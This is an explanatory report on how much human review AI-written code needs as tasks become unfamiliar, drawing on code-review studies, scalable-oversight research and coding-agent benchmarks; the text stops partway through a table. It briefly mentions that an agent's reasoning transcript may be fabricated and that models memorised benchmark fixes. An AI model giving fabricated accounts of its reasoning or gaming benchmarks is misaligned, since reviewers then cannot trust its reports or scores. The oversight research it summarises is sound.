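# How much review AI-written code needs as tasks become less familiar

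## Coding agents, code review and the question of effort

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs programs and submits a change with little step-by-step guidance. In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before it joins the project's shared code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*), and people still have to decide how closely to check it. Agents do best on work that resembles the code they learned from, so a level of checking that suits a familiar task may be far too light for an unfamiliar one. Anyone who approves such code needs to know how much more checking an unfamiliar task requires. This is also a research question in AI safety, as one case of the wider problem of supervising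 machines that produce more than people can inspect.

### One change, from instruction to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to add a feature that lets customers download their invoices as PDFs. The agent finds the invoice code, edits perhaps ten files, runs the program to see whether it produces a PDF, and writes a few tests. It then submits the edits together as a pull request, also called a change. The pull request includes a "diff", which marks every line added or removed.

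Automated checks usually come first. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google runs style checks and the relevant test suites before a change can go in. A failure blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides the block. Other programs scan the code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Some companies add an AI reviewer, a model that inspects the change and reports suspected defects. OpenAI uses one on every internal pull request, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

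Then a person reads the diff and attaches comments to particular lines. The author answers or revises until the reviewer approves, and the change then merges into the shared codebase. Over 80% of the Google changes needed at most one round of revisions, and one reviewer's approval was usually enough. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read every line or none, and the log is the same in both cases. It therefore helps to count substantive review separately, meaning human review that leaves at least one written comment. Verification is the whole effort to find out whether a change is correct, including tests, automated analysis, AI review, human review and, occasionally, mathematical proof.

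A reviewer can ask a colleague why a change looks the way it does. An agent can provide at best a transcript of its reasoning, which may be fabricated, as Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*. An agent's strengths and weaknesses are also harder to learn than a colleague's. However, the person reviewing an agent's code is often the one who requested it, and so already knows what the change is for, unlike a teammate new to the task. Heander and colleagues divide review into getting oriented, inspecting the change, discussing it and deciding whether to merge, and they expect the first stage to be shorter for a reviewer who already knows the change's purpose.

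### From inspection meetings to light review

Formal code review began at IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure centred on a meeting. A good team had four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. They studied the material beforehand, and in the meeting one of them talked the others through the logic until they had covered every branch. The team only recorded errors and did not look for solutions. Sessions stopped at two hours because teams found fewer errors after that.

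The idea came from hardware manufacturing, where, as Fagan later recalled, an error cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts and running the lot again. The equivalent claim for software was that reworking an error early cost 10 to 100 times less than reworking it in the last half of the process. People still repeat that ratio, but Fagan offered IBM's figures as illustrations and warned that they would not represent every situation. They are a poor guide to the cost of a defect in a web service whose owners can patch it the same afternoon.

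Inspection found errors but took a lot of labour. Fagan put the full process for systems software, from overview to follow-up, at 90 to 100 person-hours. Industrial adoption stayed low, and Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) cite complaints about time, cost and the difficulty of scheduling meetings in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*. Meanwhile, open-source projects had developed a lighter process in which an author emailed a proposed change to a list and people who knew that part of the code replied. The projects required each contribution to be small, independent and complete. Most reviewed changes before committing them, though some let trusted developers commit first and receive comments afterwards.

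Companies adopted much the same habits, using web tools instead of mailing lists. The median change at Google altered 24 lines, compared with 263 at Lucent, a telecommunications firm that used the older inspections. So today's light review developed around small changes, read by people who mostly knew the code. An agent's change meets neither condition when it spans ten files in a part of the system nobody has looked at for years.

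### What review is for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft and found that the most common reason for reviewing code was to find defects, which 44% ranked first. They then classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors. Twice as many suggested improvements to readability, consistency or tidiness. This shows that a reviewer may be busy and useful while finding few defects. It does not show that review is bad at catching them, since nobody knew how many the code contained, and one comment about a security hole can matter more than fifty about variable names.

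Here, a defect is a fault that makes code behave wrongly or insecurely. Clumsy structure and bad naming are faults but not defects, and they mainly cause trouble for whoever must change the code later. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review to make developers write code others could understand, and to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of it.

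Review also determines who is accountable for the code. Practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code partly for legal and organisational reasons, because a tool cannot bear responsibility. Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability as shared by the team when colleagues reviewed their code, but felt solely accountable when the reviewer was an AI.

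These purposes make it harder to reduce review. When a colleague writes code, at least the author understands it, but when an agent writes it, review may be the only time any human comes to understand the change. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. That is hard to fault as a statement about accountability, but it is too strong if the only aim is to catch defects, since a good test suite catches some that no reader noticed.

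### Scalable oversight, and why researchers study it on code

Scalable oversight means methods for keeping people able to judge AI work as it becomes too plentiful and too difficult for them to check unaided. An early paper on the problem, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), considered cases where a designer may know exactly what the system should do but lack the resources to check it often. Its example was a cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers but set aside a lost phone. The robot could settle any doubtful case by asking the people in the office, but it cannot ask about every object. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to the supervisors' skill, considering systems that may outperform them at most of what a task requires.

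Agents can produce too much code for people to review, or code that is too difficult for them to judge, and Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before difficulty does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a more ordinary problem, an agent working outside the reviewer's expertise, which doesn't require a superhuman model. This resembles the experimental design that Bowman and colleagues call "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts evaluate the result at the end. A generalist reviewing an agent's change to a cryptography library is in the non-expert's position, usually without an expert to evaluate the result.

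Code appeals to researchers because it can be run and its errors can be counted. Earlier oversight experiments had mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then counted how many other contractors and AI critics caught. In ordinary review, nobody knows how many bugs were missed. Code also has a practical advantage. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz observed that developers already use and trust code review, so a new method can fit into an existing routine.

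Code can run and pass the obvious tests without doing what was asked. One task in the work of McAleese and colleagues asked for a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The model's answer checked only whether the file's path started with those characters. It would pass a test that opens a permitted file and another that tries to open a file elsewhere and expects a refusal. But it would also open files in a directory called "/safedir2", which an attacker could create. Fagan's definition of an error already covered such cases, since it included any departure from the specified result.

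The specification is often the weak point. Heander and colleagues asked 17 practitioners what goes wrong in reviewing AI-written changes. Broken code came up most often, with 13 mentions, and misread intent came second, with 8. These counts come from workshop notes and are not error rates, but tests can easily miss misread intent, particularly when the agent that misread the instruction also wrote the tests. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes how some programmers now judge AI-made software purely by how it behaves, without reading the source code, a style known as "vibe coding". This leaves them exposed to faults in any behavior they did not think to test.

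### The question in quantities

Three numbers govern how much a further hour of review is worth: how many defects the change is likely to hold, what each costs if it escapes, and what share of them the reviewer would find in that hour. An escaped defect is one that survives every check and enters the codebase. Multiplied together, the three give the expected saving:

value of the next hour = expected defects × share found in that hour × cost of an escaped defect

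In a hypothetical case where a code change contains 0.5 defects on average, an escaped defect costs $4,000, and an hour of review finds a fifth of the defects present, that hour is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × $4,000, or $400. This is probably more than the reviewer is paid for the hour. The share of defects found in an hour depends on the review rate (lines of code read per reviewer-hour) and the detection rate (the share of the defects present that a check finds), which researchers measure separately.

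When a task is unfamiliar, the agent may make more mistakes and the reviewer may take longer to find them. The first effect raises the value of an hour of review, and the second lowers it. If the expected number of defects doubles and the share found halves, the hour is still worth $400, but the change is merged with an average of 0.9 defects instead of 0.4. Unfamiliar work may therefore need a different reviewer or a different kind of check, rather than more of the same review.

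The same arithmetic applies to a single comment from an AI reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only when the chance that it is right, multiplied by what it would save, exceeds the human effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Two measures describe how well a reviewer does this. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. Raising one usually lowers the other. Even a correct comment can have negative value, and their example is one that points out a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook.

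### Novelty, difficulty, size and stakes

Task novelty is how far a task is from patterns that are common in the agent's knowledge, the codebase or the reviewer's knowledge. A task is often novel by one of these measures and familiar by another. A bank's in-house reporting language may be unfamiliar to an agent but well known to the bank's own reviewers. A web technique that agents have seen in thousands of public projects may never have been used in a twenty-year-old codebase. A reviewer who joined last week will find most of the code new, even if the task is ordinary. Novelty to the agent mainly affects how many defects there are, while novelty to the reviewer mainly affects how quickly they are found.

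It is easy to confuse novelty with other reasons for caution:

- **Difficulty.** Deleting an entry from a self-balancing tree is hard to get right, but textbooks and public code are full of worked versions, so the task is difficult and familiar.
- **Size.** Renaming a function across four hundred files makes a huge change and a familiar one. A three-line edit to an unknown scheduler is tiny, yet the reviewer may have to "read through much more code than that being reviewed", as one of Bacchelli and Bird's respondents put it.
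- **Stakes.** A routine edit to payment code is familiar and high-stakes. A throwaway script in an obscure language is novel and low-stakes, and if it fails someone runs it again.

In the arithmetic above, stakes enter through the cost of an escaped defect, which novelty mostly leaves alone.

Some evidence suggests that these distinctions matter to reviewers in practice. McAleese and colleagues attributed their contractors' catching fewer planted bugs than the AI critics first to short reviews, then to missing domain knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, not an experimental result, but it lists unfamiliarity and difficulty as separate causes. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found in a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar that developers generally preferred AI-led reviews, depending on how well they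 knew the codebase and how serious the pull request was.

No study found so far measures how a task's novelty affects the agent's defects and, in turn, the hours a reviewer needs. Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. Any answer must therefore draw on work done for other purposes. Decades of experiments and company logs show how people review code, but people wrote most of that code. Tests of agents on unfamiliar tasks show how often the agents fail, generally without a reviewer, and trials of AI reviewers mostly count bugs that somebody had already found or planted. Multiplying a defect rate from one setting by a detection rate from another gives an estimate that nobody has measured directly and that is less certain than either rate.

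## Judging how novel a task is and what that does to agents' errors

A reviewer has to judge how novel a task is before anyone knows whether the code is right. The task may be new to the model behind the agent, to the codebase or to the reviewer, and each kind of novelty has different evidence. Public code and release dates give some indication of what the model has seen. The project's history shows what is normal in that codebase, and the reviewer's own record shows which parts they know. The agent's attempts at the task provide some further evidence. Several of these signs indicate novelty fairly well but are nearly useless for finding bugs, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

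### What the model has probably seen

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders use public code as a stand-in. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted the GitHub repositories tagged with various programming languages. Python had 684,596. Esoteric languages, which programmers invent as puzzles or jokes rather than for work, had far fewer. Brainfuck, which has only eight one-character commands, had 2,028. Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, had 125, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like the script of a play, had 11.

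Anyone can count a language's repositories in minutes, and the count clearly separates Python from a puzzle language. But it is a poor guide to which of two rare languages will cause more trouble. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six agents on Whitespace and Brainfuck. All six solved more problems in Whitespace, although Brainfuck has sixteen times as many repositories. How a language works evidently matters as well as how rare it is.

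The obvious sign of novelty for a library is a version released after the model's training data ends. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) installed two versions of each library, one from December 2023 or earlier and one newer, and listed the public functions that were new or took different arguments. A team could run the same comparison using its own model's cutoff date. Changed functions are easier to miss than new ones because the name looks familiar and the model has probably learned the old version.

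Private interfaces have no public examples to count. A company's internal configuration format is new to any model that never trained on the company's code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists private dependencies, sparse tests and organisation-specific conventions as things that real workloads may contain and public benchmarks may omit. Conventions are probably the hardest to notice. For example, an agent can write ordinary Python that breaks a local rule requiring every edit to a customer record to go through one particular function.

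### What is normal in the codebase

Programmers write repetitive code, which makes it possible to measure how unusual a line is. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, trained a simple statistical model on a project's other files and on the rest of the file in question. The model then assigned a probability to each token (a word or symbol) in a line. The line's surprise, or entropy, is an average over its N tokens:

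surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token given its context)

A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1/64 adds 6. Because the model learns from a single project, the score measures novelty to that codebase, and a line that is common elsewhere can still score high.

Ray and colleagues applied the measure to 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects. In fixes that removed at most two lines, the removed lines were on average 1.67 to 1.80 bits more surprising than other lines. The gap shrank to about 0.8 bits when they included fixes that removed up to 30 lines, perhaps because larger fixes also remove lines that were never wrong. In one bug in the networking library Netty, a programmer had called the method setSuccess, although the same file used trySuccess three times. The line scored 5.96 bits before the fix and 1.34 after.

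A mistake copied from nearby code causes no such surprise. In another case, a programmer copied a line containing the name maxChunkSize and forgot to change it to maxHeaderSize. The wrong line scored low because the project already contained it, and correcting it raised the score by 5.75 bits. A harmless logging statement scored high only because it was new.

Later work further weakens the link between unpredictable code and bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used collections of bug fixes that exclude unrelated edits. Buggy lines were again less predictable than other lines, but the corrected lines were on average just as unpredictable. Searching for bugs by unpredictability alone gave a precision below 1%. Mistakes seem to happen where code is unusual for the project, and the code stays unusual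 after the fix. Unpredictability is therefore a poor way to find bugs, but still a reasonable way to find the parts of a change that have no precedent in the project.

AI authorship may reduce the measure's sensitivity further, because a model writes by choosing tokens it assigns high probability. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, all now old, on completing bug-prone code. Of the bugs they wrote, 44% were identical to historical ones. Any measure based on resemblance to past code would score such a bug as normal.

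Whole changes have precedents too. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) uses the entropy of words extracted from source code to detect unusual changes, and a developer can do a rough version of this by searching the project's log for earlier edits of the same kind. But changes with similar wording may be different tasks. A change that makes the program retry a failed email is a poor precedent for one that retries a failed payment, because the customer might pay twice.

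The agent's record in the repository is another sign. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance problems that six agents had tried to fix in 582 repositories. Maintainers accepted 31% to 37% of fixes from agents with little track record in the repository, and 70% from those with the most. But acceptance is weak evidence of correctness. Of 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues examined, 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered.

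An agent's good record in one repository may also be a poor guide to how it will do in the next. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed. About two-fifths of the variation lay between repositories, even after he accounted for the agent, the change and the repository's visible attributes. Repositories also differed more in their handling of agents' changes than of people's, with 1.76 times the variance. Waiting time is not an error rate, and slow maintainers could explain some of these differences, but they are a reason to be wary of judging an agent by an average over many projects.

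### What the reviewer knows

Version control shows whether a reviewer has edited or reviewed the affected files before. Judging familiarity by this record overstates the knowledge of someone who last worked on a file five years ago and understates that of a specialist who has built the same thing elsewhere. A manager could instead ask the reviewer, before they read the diff, what else in the system depends on the code.

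### What the agent's attempts give away

Using the model's own uncertainty to judge risk would avoid having to guess what was in its training data. Researchers usually score such signals by AUC, which here means the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failing program as riskier than a randomly chosen passing one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, computed 17 signals for programs from four small open models. Some signals used token probabilities, some compared up to ten attempts at the same problem, and some asked a model to judge the result. The best signal for each combination of model and test set had an AUC of only 0.598 to 0.696, and which signal was best varied between combinations. This is partly because a model assigns probabilities to tokens, while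 correctness depends on what the finished program does. In their example, the model assigned similar confidence to a program that correctly compares every pair of numbers in a list and one that wrongly compares only neighbours.

Two correct programs can look quite different, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) warns that disagreement between attempts may not be enough to show an error. Producing the extra attempts also costs money. A model's stated confidence is cheaper to get, but *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) found it unreliable in small models.

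Signals designed for code do somewhat better than those borrowed from ordinary text. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combined three of them: the uncertainty of the five least certain tokens, the disagreement among ten plans written in plain language, and the share of the model's own ten tests that its program failed. Across five open models, the combination averaged an AUC of 0.776, against 0.696 for the best borrowed method.

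A hypothetical case shows what 0.776 means in practice. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are wrong and a team has time to read 20 closely. A random 20 would include about two of the wrong ones. The 20 with the riskiest scores would include about five, assuming the scores of right and wrong changes follow bell curves of equal width. That is an improvement, but about half the wrong changes would still get only a light check.

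Signals from whole agent runs are less well studied. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models on 200 questions. Models that took many different routes to the same question were wrong more often, but hard questions cause both the varied routes and the mistakes. On easy questions, the gap in error rates was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and almost zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly always right. Disagreement between runs may therefore indicate difficulty more than novelty, though a reviewer would want to know about either.

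Much better information may exist inside the model. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of models running as coding agents. It predicted whether the current code was correct with an AUC of up to 0.83, and predicted the outcome of edits better than chance up to about 25 steps before the agent made them. People who use a closed model through an API can't access those activations, so for now only the companies that run those models can use this method.

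Failed runs are easier to see because most agents keep a log. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra varied how many times an agent could run its code on each problem, from three times to no limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems as the limit rose, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero at every limit. A long series of failures with no progress is therefore a fair sign that the agent has no workable approach. The length of the log is less informative. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that the median number of steps ranged from 33 to 166 across models, with little relation to their scores. They also treated five failures in five attempts as a reason to check whether the test itself was broken.

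### Six agents in four strange languages

The clearest evidence on error rates comes from the June 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, which tested agents on simple problems in unusual programming languages. Six agents attempted the same 80 short exercises, such as sorting numbers or finding a greatest common divisor, in Brainfuck, Whitespace, Shakespeare and Befunge-98. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid of characters. Sharma and Chopra had found that the strongest models solved all 80 exercises in Python and JavaScript at the first attempt, so the language itself was the main obstacle.

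Each agent worked through the exercises in order, in a single session per language. It could edit files and run programs without limit, and it kept what it had built for earlier problems. It could submit up to three times per problem. Each submission was run against six hidden tests, and the agent saw only how many passed. A problem counted as solved only if one submission passed all six.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, next to its score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from popular Python projects.

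| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
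| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The six agents score within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their mean scores in the esoteric languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 beats both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but comes last in the esoteric languages. A team that chose it for its SWE-bench score could not have predicted this from that score. Some mainstream benchmarks show larger differences, and the same agents were 33.3 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

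The reason for much of the difference is in the logs. On the fourth easy Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, and it failed the hidden tests. Brainfuck has no variables or functions. A program moves a pointer along a row of memory cells and changes the current cell's value by one at a time, so the programmer must keep track of what every cell holds and where the pointer is. A small edit early in the program can break all the code after it.

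The agent then switched to writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, an approach Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Nobody had suggested this in the instructions. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and write a routine once, such as one for decimal arithmetic, and reuse it. The generated program was 24,500 bytes long, thirteen times the length of the failed one, and passed all six tests.

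When they forbade it, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python kept most or all of the benefit. The agents had done well by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

When an agent uses a familiar language to generate an unfamiliar format, it may be better to review the generator than its output, provided that someone also tests the output. Hardly anyone could review 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, but a competent Python programmer could review the Python program that generated it.

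Weaker agents mostly had trouble building a generator rather than thinking of one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to build a generator. It solved 64 with a small library of working helper code that contained no solved problems. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. A team might therefore reduce some agents' errors on a private interface by supplying working code for it.

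The scores reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, because people designed these languages to be awkward. The exercises are also much shorter than ordinary software work. The models' training data are secret, so nobody can be sure how much Brainfuck they contain. Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues avoid this problem in *CFLBench* by inventing 19 small languages that no model can have seen.

The study probably understates the risk in one respect. When Opus submitted its faulty hand-written program, it learned from the hidden tests that it had failed, and it tried again. An agent that opens a pull request usually gets no such feedback, so the faulty version would have gone to a reviewer as finished work.

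### New libraries and a new working language

Esoteric languages stand in for less exotic problems, such as using a library released after the model was trained. Liu and colleagues asked six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to fill in a missing piece of a Python program that had to call a new or changed function. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 1,670 tasks.

Without documentation, the model scored near zero because Liu and colleagues kept only tasks it had failed in all three attempts. It got only 3.2% right with a prose description of how the function worked, 43.0% with the function's name and arguments, 50.0% with its source code, and 67.2% with examples of its use. With everything together, it got 71.4%.

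Adding the precise list of arguments to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions that had changed, but made little difference for entirely new ones. The model did worse when it received the five closest matches from a collection of documentation instead of the right entry alone, even on tasks where the right entry was among the five. Knowing that an agent had access to the documentation is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

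These are small models completing fragments, and a current agent would do better. But this model still made errors nearly three times in ten with full documentation, which shows that documentation makes a task less novel to the model without removing the novelty entirely.

In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024. They translated 155 standard Python exercises into it. Unaided, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3.23%, Qwen3-Max 7.74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.16%. When the models could search the official documentation and run their code, the scores rose to 63.23%, 73.55% and 81.94% respectively. Qwen3-Max scored 53.55% when it could read the documentation but not run its code.

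Models also did better in Cangjie when they had existing Cangjie code to work from. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max got none right when translating Java programs into the language unaided, but they fixed 56.25% and 62.50%, respectively, of Cangjie programs with a single bug. The two tasks differ in other ways, but a nearly correct program shows the model syntax it doesn't know. This is a reason to treat editing existing code as less novel than writing a new file in the same rare language.

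A reviewer should care about how programs fail as well as how often. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 18% of the Cangjie exercises wrong, but about three-quarters of those wrong programs did not compile, so an automatic check rejects them before anyone reads them. The remaining wrong programs, which did compile, were 4.5% of all the programs it wrote.

Other systems make errors that are harder to notice. Cangjie Translator, a small model that researchers trained to translate Java into Cangjie, produced code that compiled 85.45% of the time and was correct 61.21% of the time, so about a quarter of its output compiled but was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tools produced code that compiled about as often on the same task, but only 7% of its output compiled and was wrong. Training on a rare language can evidently teach a model to write code that compiles before it can write code that is correct,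 which leaves reviewers to find errors the compiler doesn't catch.

### Real codebases and newer models

All the agents in the June study now have successors. It is harder to find out how agents do on large codebases with tasks they cannot have seen, and SWE-bench Verified no longer measures this reliably. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited and evidence that leading models had memorised some of the official fixes. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

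Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore asked working engineers to write 100 new tasks for 87 open-source projects they knew well. The median request is 148 words, while the engineer's own solution changes 471 lines. Nobody had published the solutions, and most tasks start from versions of the code dated August or September 2026. Hidden tests give partial credit, with the score capped if the change lacks something essential.

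In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and three others between 32% and 34%. Each model tried every task five times. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five attempts. For the four lowest-scoring models, fewer than 4% of attempts earned full credit.

The study shows that engineers can still write realistic requests, solvable in a few hundred lines, that the best agents often complete only in part. Its figures don't measure how much unfamiliarity increases agents' errors, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, and there is no matching set of familiar tasks for comparison. The projects are also public, so the models may well have trained on earlier versions of them.

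The warning about averages also applies to current models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a point of each other on DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, but 27 points apart on these tasks. Both sets of tasks are new to the models, so novelty alone cannot explain the wider gap, and the two benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring. A team still cannot treat a score from either benchmark as its own error rate.

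Many companies care most about private code, but there is little evidence on how often agents make errors in it. Private code differs from public code in scale and conventions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) drew tasks from two private industry repositories that averaged over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects in the same work. Those tasks test AI reviewers rather than agents that write code. For now, a company has to work out an error rate for private code from its own records or guess from public tests.

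### Whether better models make novelty irrelevant

Some of these results support the objection that novelty is a temporary problem. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems when it had to write each program in one pass. Scores were not much higher in early tests with tools, and OpenAI's Codex agent was listed at 13.8% on the benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench. By June, the same GPT-5.4 model solved 98.8% working as an agent in Codex. When a strong agent does small tasks in a documented language and can run its code, the language's rarity is no longer much of a reason for extra checking.

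That claim depends heavily on the agent having an interpreter, some indication of what the right output looks like, and freedom to choose its own method. GPT-5.4 xhigh lost most of its advantage when it could not use a generator, and Qwen3-Max lost 20 points on Cangjie when it could not run its code. Much private software is hard to run in isolation. An agent editing the interface to a bank's mainframe may have no mainframe to test it on, and using a better model would not change that. Many teams also use cheaper models than the best available, and the gap between strong and weak agents was widest on the unfamiliar tasks.

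As models improve, the tasks that count as novel also change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some Cangjie from memory, while two other large models wrote almost none. A list of "unfamiliar" technologies goes out of date with each new model, which is why Liu and colleagues built their benchmark so that others can rerun it. Newly released libraries and a company's unpublished conventions will remain unfamiliar.

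Even when an agent's average accuracy is very high, reviewers still have to find its errors. Suppose a better agent gets 2% of unfamiliar changes wrong instead of 20%. If each escaped defect does as much harm as before and reviewers are as likely to catch it, an hour spent reviewing unfamiliar changes prevents a tenth as much harm, and the objection is right to that extent. But if the agent's error rate on familiar changes also fell, from 2% to 0.2%, unfamiliar changes would still be ten times as likely to be wrong and would still deserve priority. Reviewers would also see only about one bad change in every 50 unfamiliar ones, which would give them little practice at noticing errors.

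## What an hour of human review finds

When a change looks risky, people usually have someone read it more carefully. How much that helps depends on how fast a reviewer can read code and still notice its defects. A common rule, from a 2006 study at Cisco, is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The advice is sensible, but the Cisco data only weakly support the exact numbers. Records of programmers checking their own work and of inspections at Lucent are better evidence of how much extra review time helps.

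### The Cisco limits

Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's conferencing software, before it joined the codebase. Smart Bear Software's review tool recorded the lines, person-hours and defects in each of 2,500 reviews, and Smart Bear summarised its analysis on the trade website CM Crossroads. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and Smart Bear set 400 as the absolute maximum. They also found fewer when they read faster, and Smart Bear recommended a maximum of 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suspected that anyone going faster than 1,000 was not really looking at the code.

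These were working developers reviewing production code, which few experiments can offer. However, Smart Bear was assessing its own product, as its founder, Jason Cohen, made clear in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. The company sells a quick kind of review that needs no meetings, so it had an interest in finding that this works, but it had no obvious reason to tell customers to read more slowly.

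A bigger problem is that Smart Bear counted the defects reviewers found without knowing how many there were. It judged reviewers by defects found per thousand lines, which works only if all the changes have about the same density of defects.

In about 15% of the reviews in Smart Bear's study, the author had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those. Smart Bear considered whether the notes had made reviewers careless, as its reasoning about large changes would imply, but after examining 300 of the annotated reviews it concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. That may well be right, but if so, the low counts in some large changes could also reflect good code rather than poor reviewing.

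The one-hour limit has a different flaw. Smart Bear argued that if nobody should review more than 400 lines, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. But a speed limit only sets a minimum time. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour is within both limits and needs two hours for 400 lines. Smart Bear also said that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes, which is plausible but isn't a finding from Cisco.

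Many engineers accept much larger changes than Smart Bear recommends. In a 2022 survey of 75 engineers from industry and open-source projects, the median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 lines, which would take four hours to read at 200 lines an hour. The survey did not test how many defects engineers find in a change of that size, and some may accept it because they intend to skim it.

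### Why defects per line falls as changes grow

Defects per line is the number of defects divided by the number of lines, so a graph of defects per line against lines has the number of lines on both axes. The graph slopes downwards even if reviewers find the same number of defects in every change. In these invented figures, every review finds exactly four defects.

| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Share found if every change has 5 defects | Share found if code has 40 defects per 1,000 lines |
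|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
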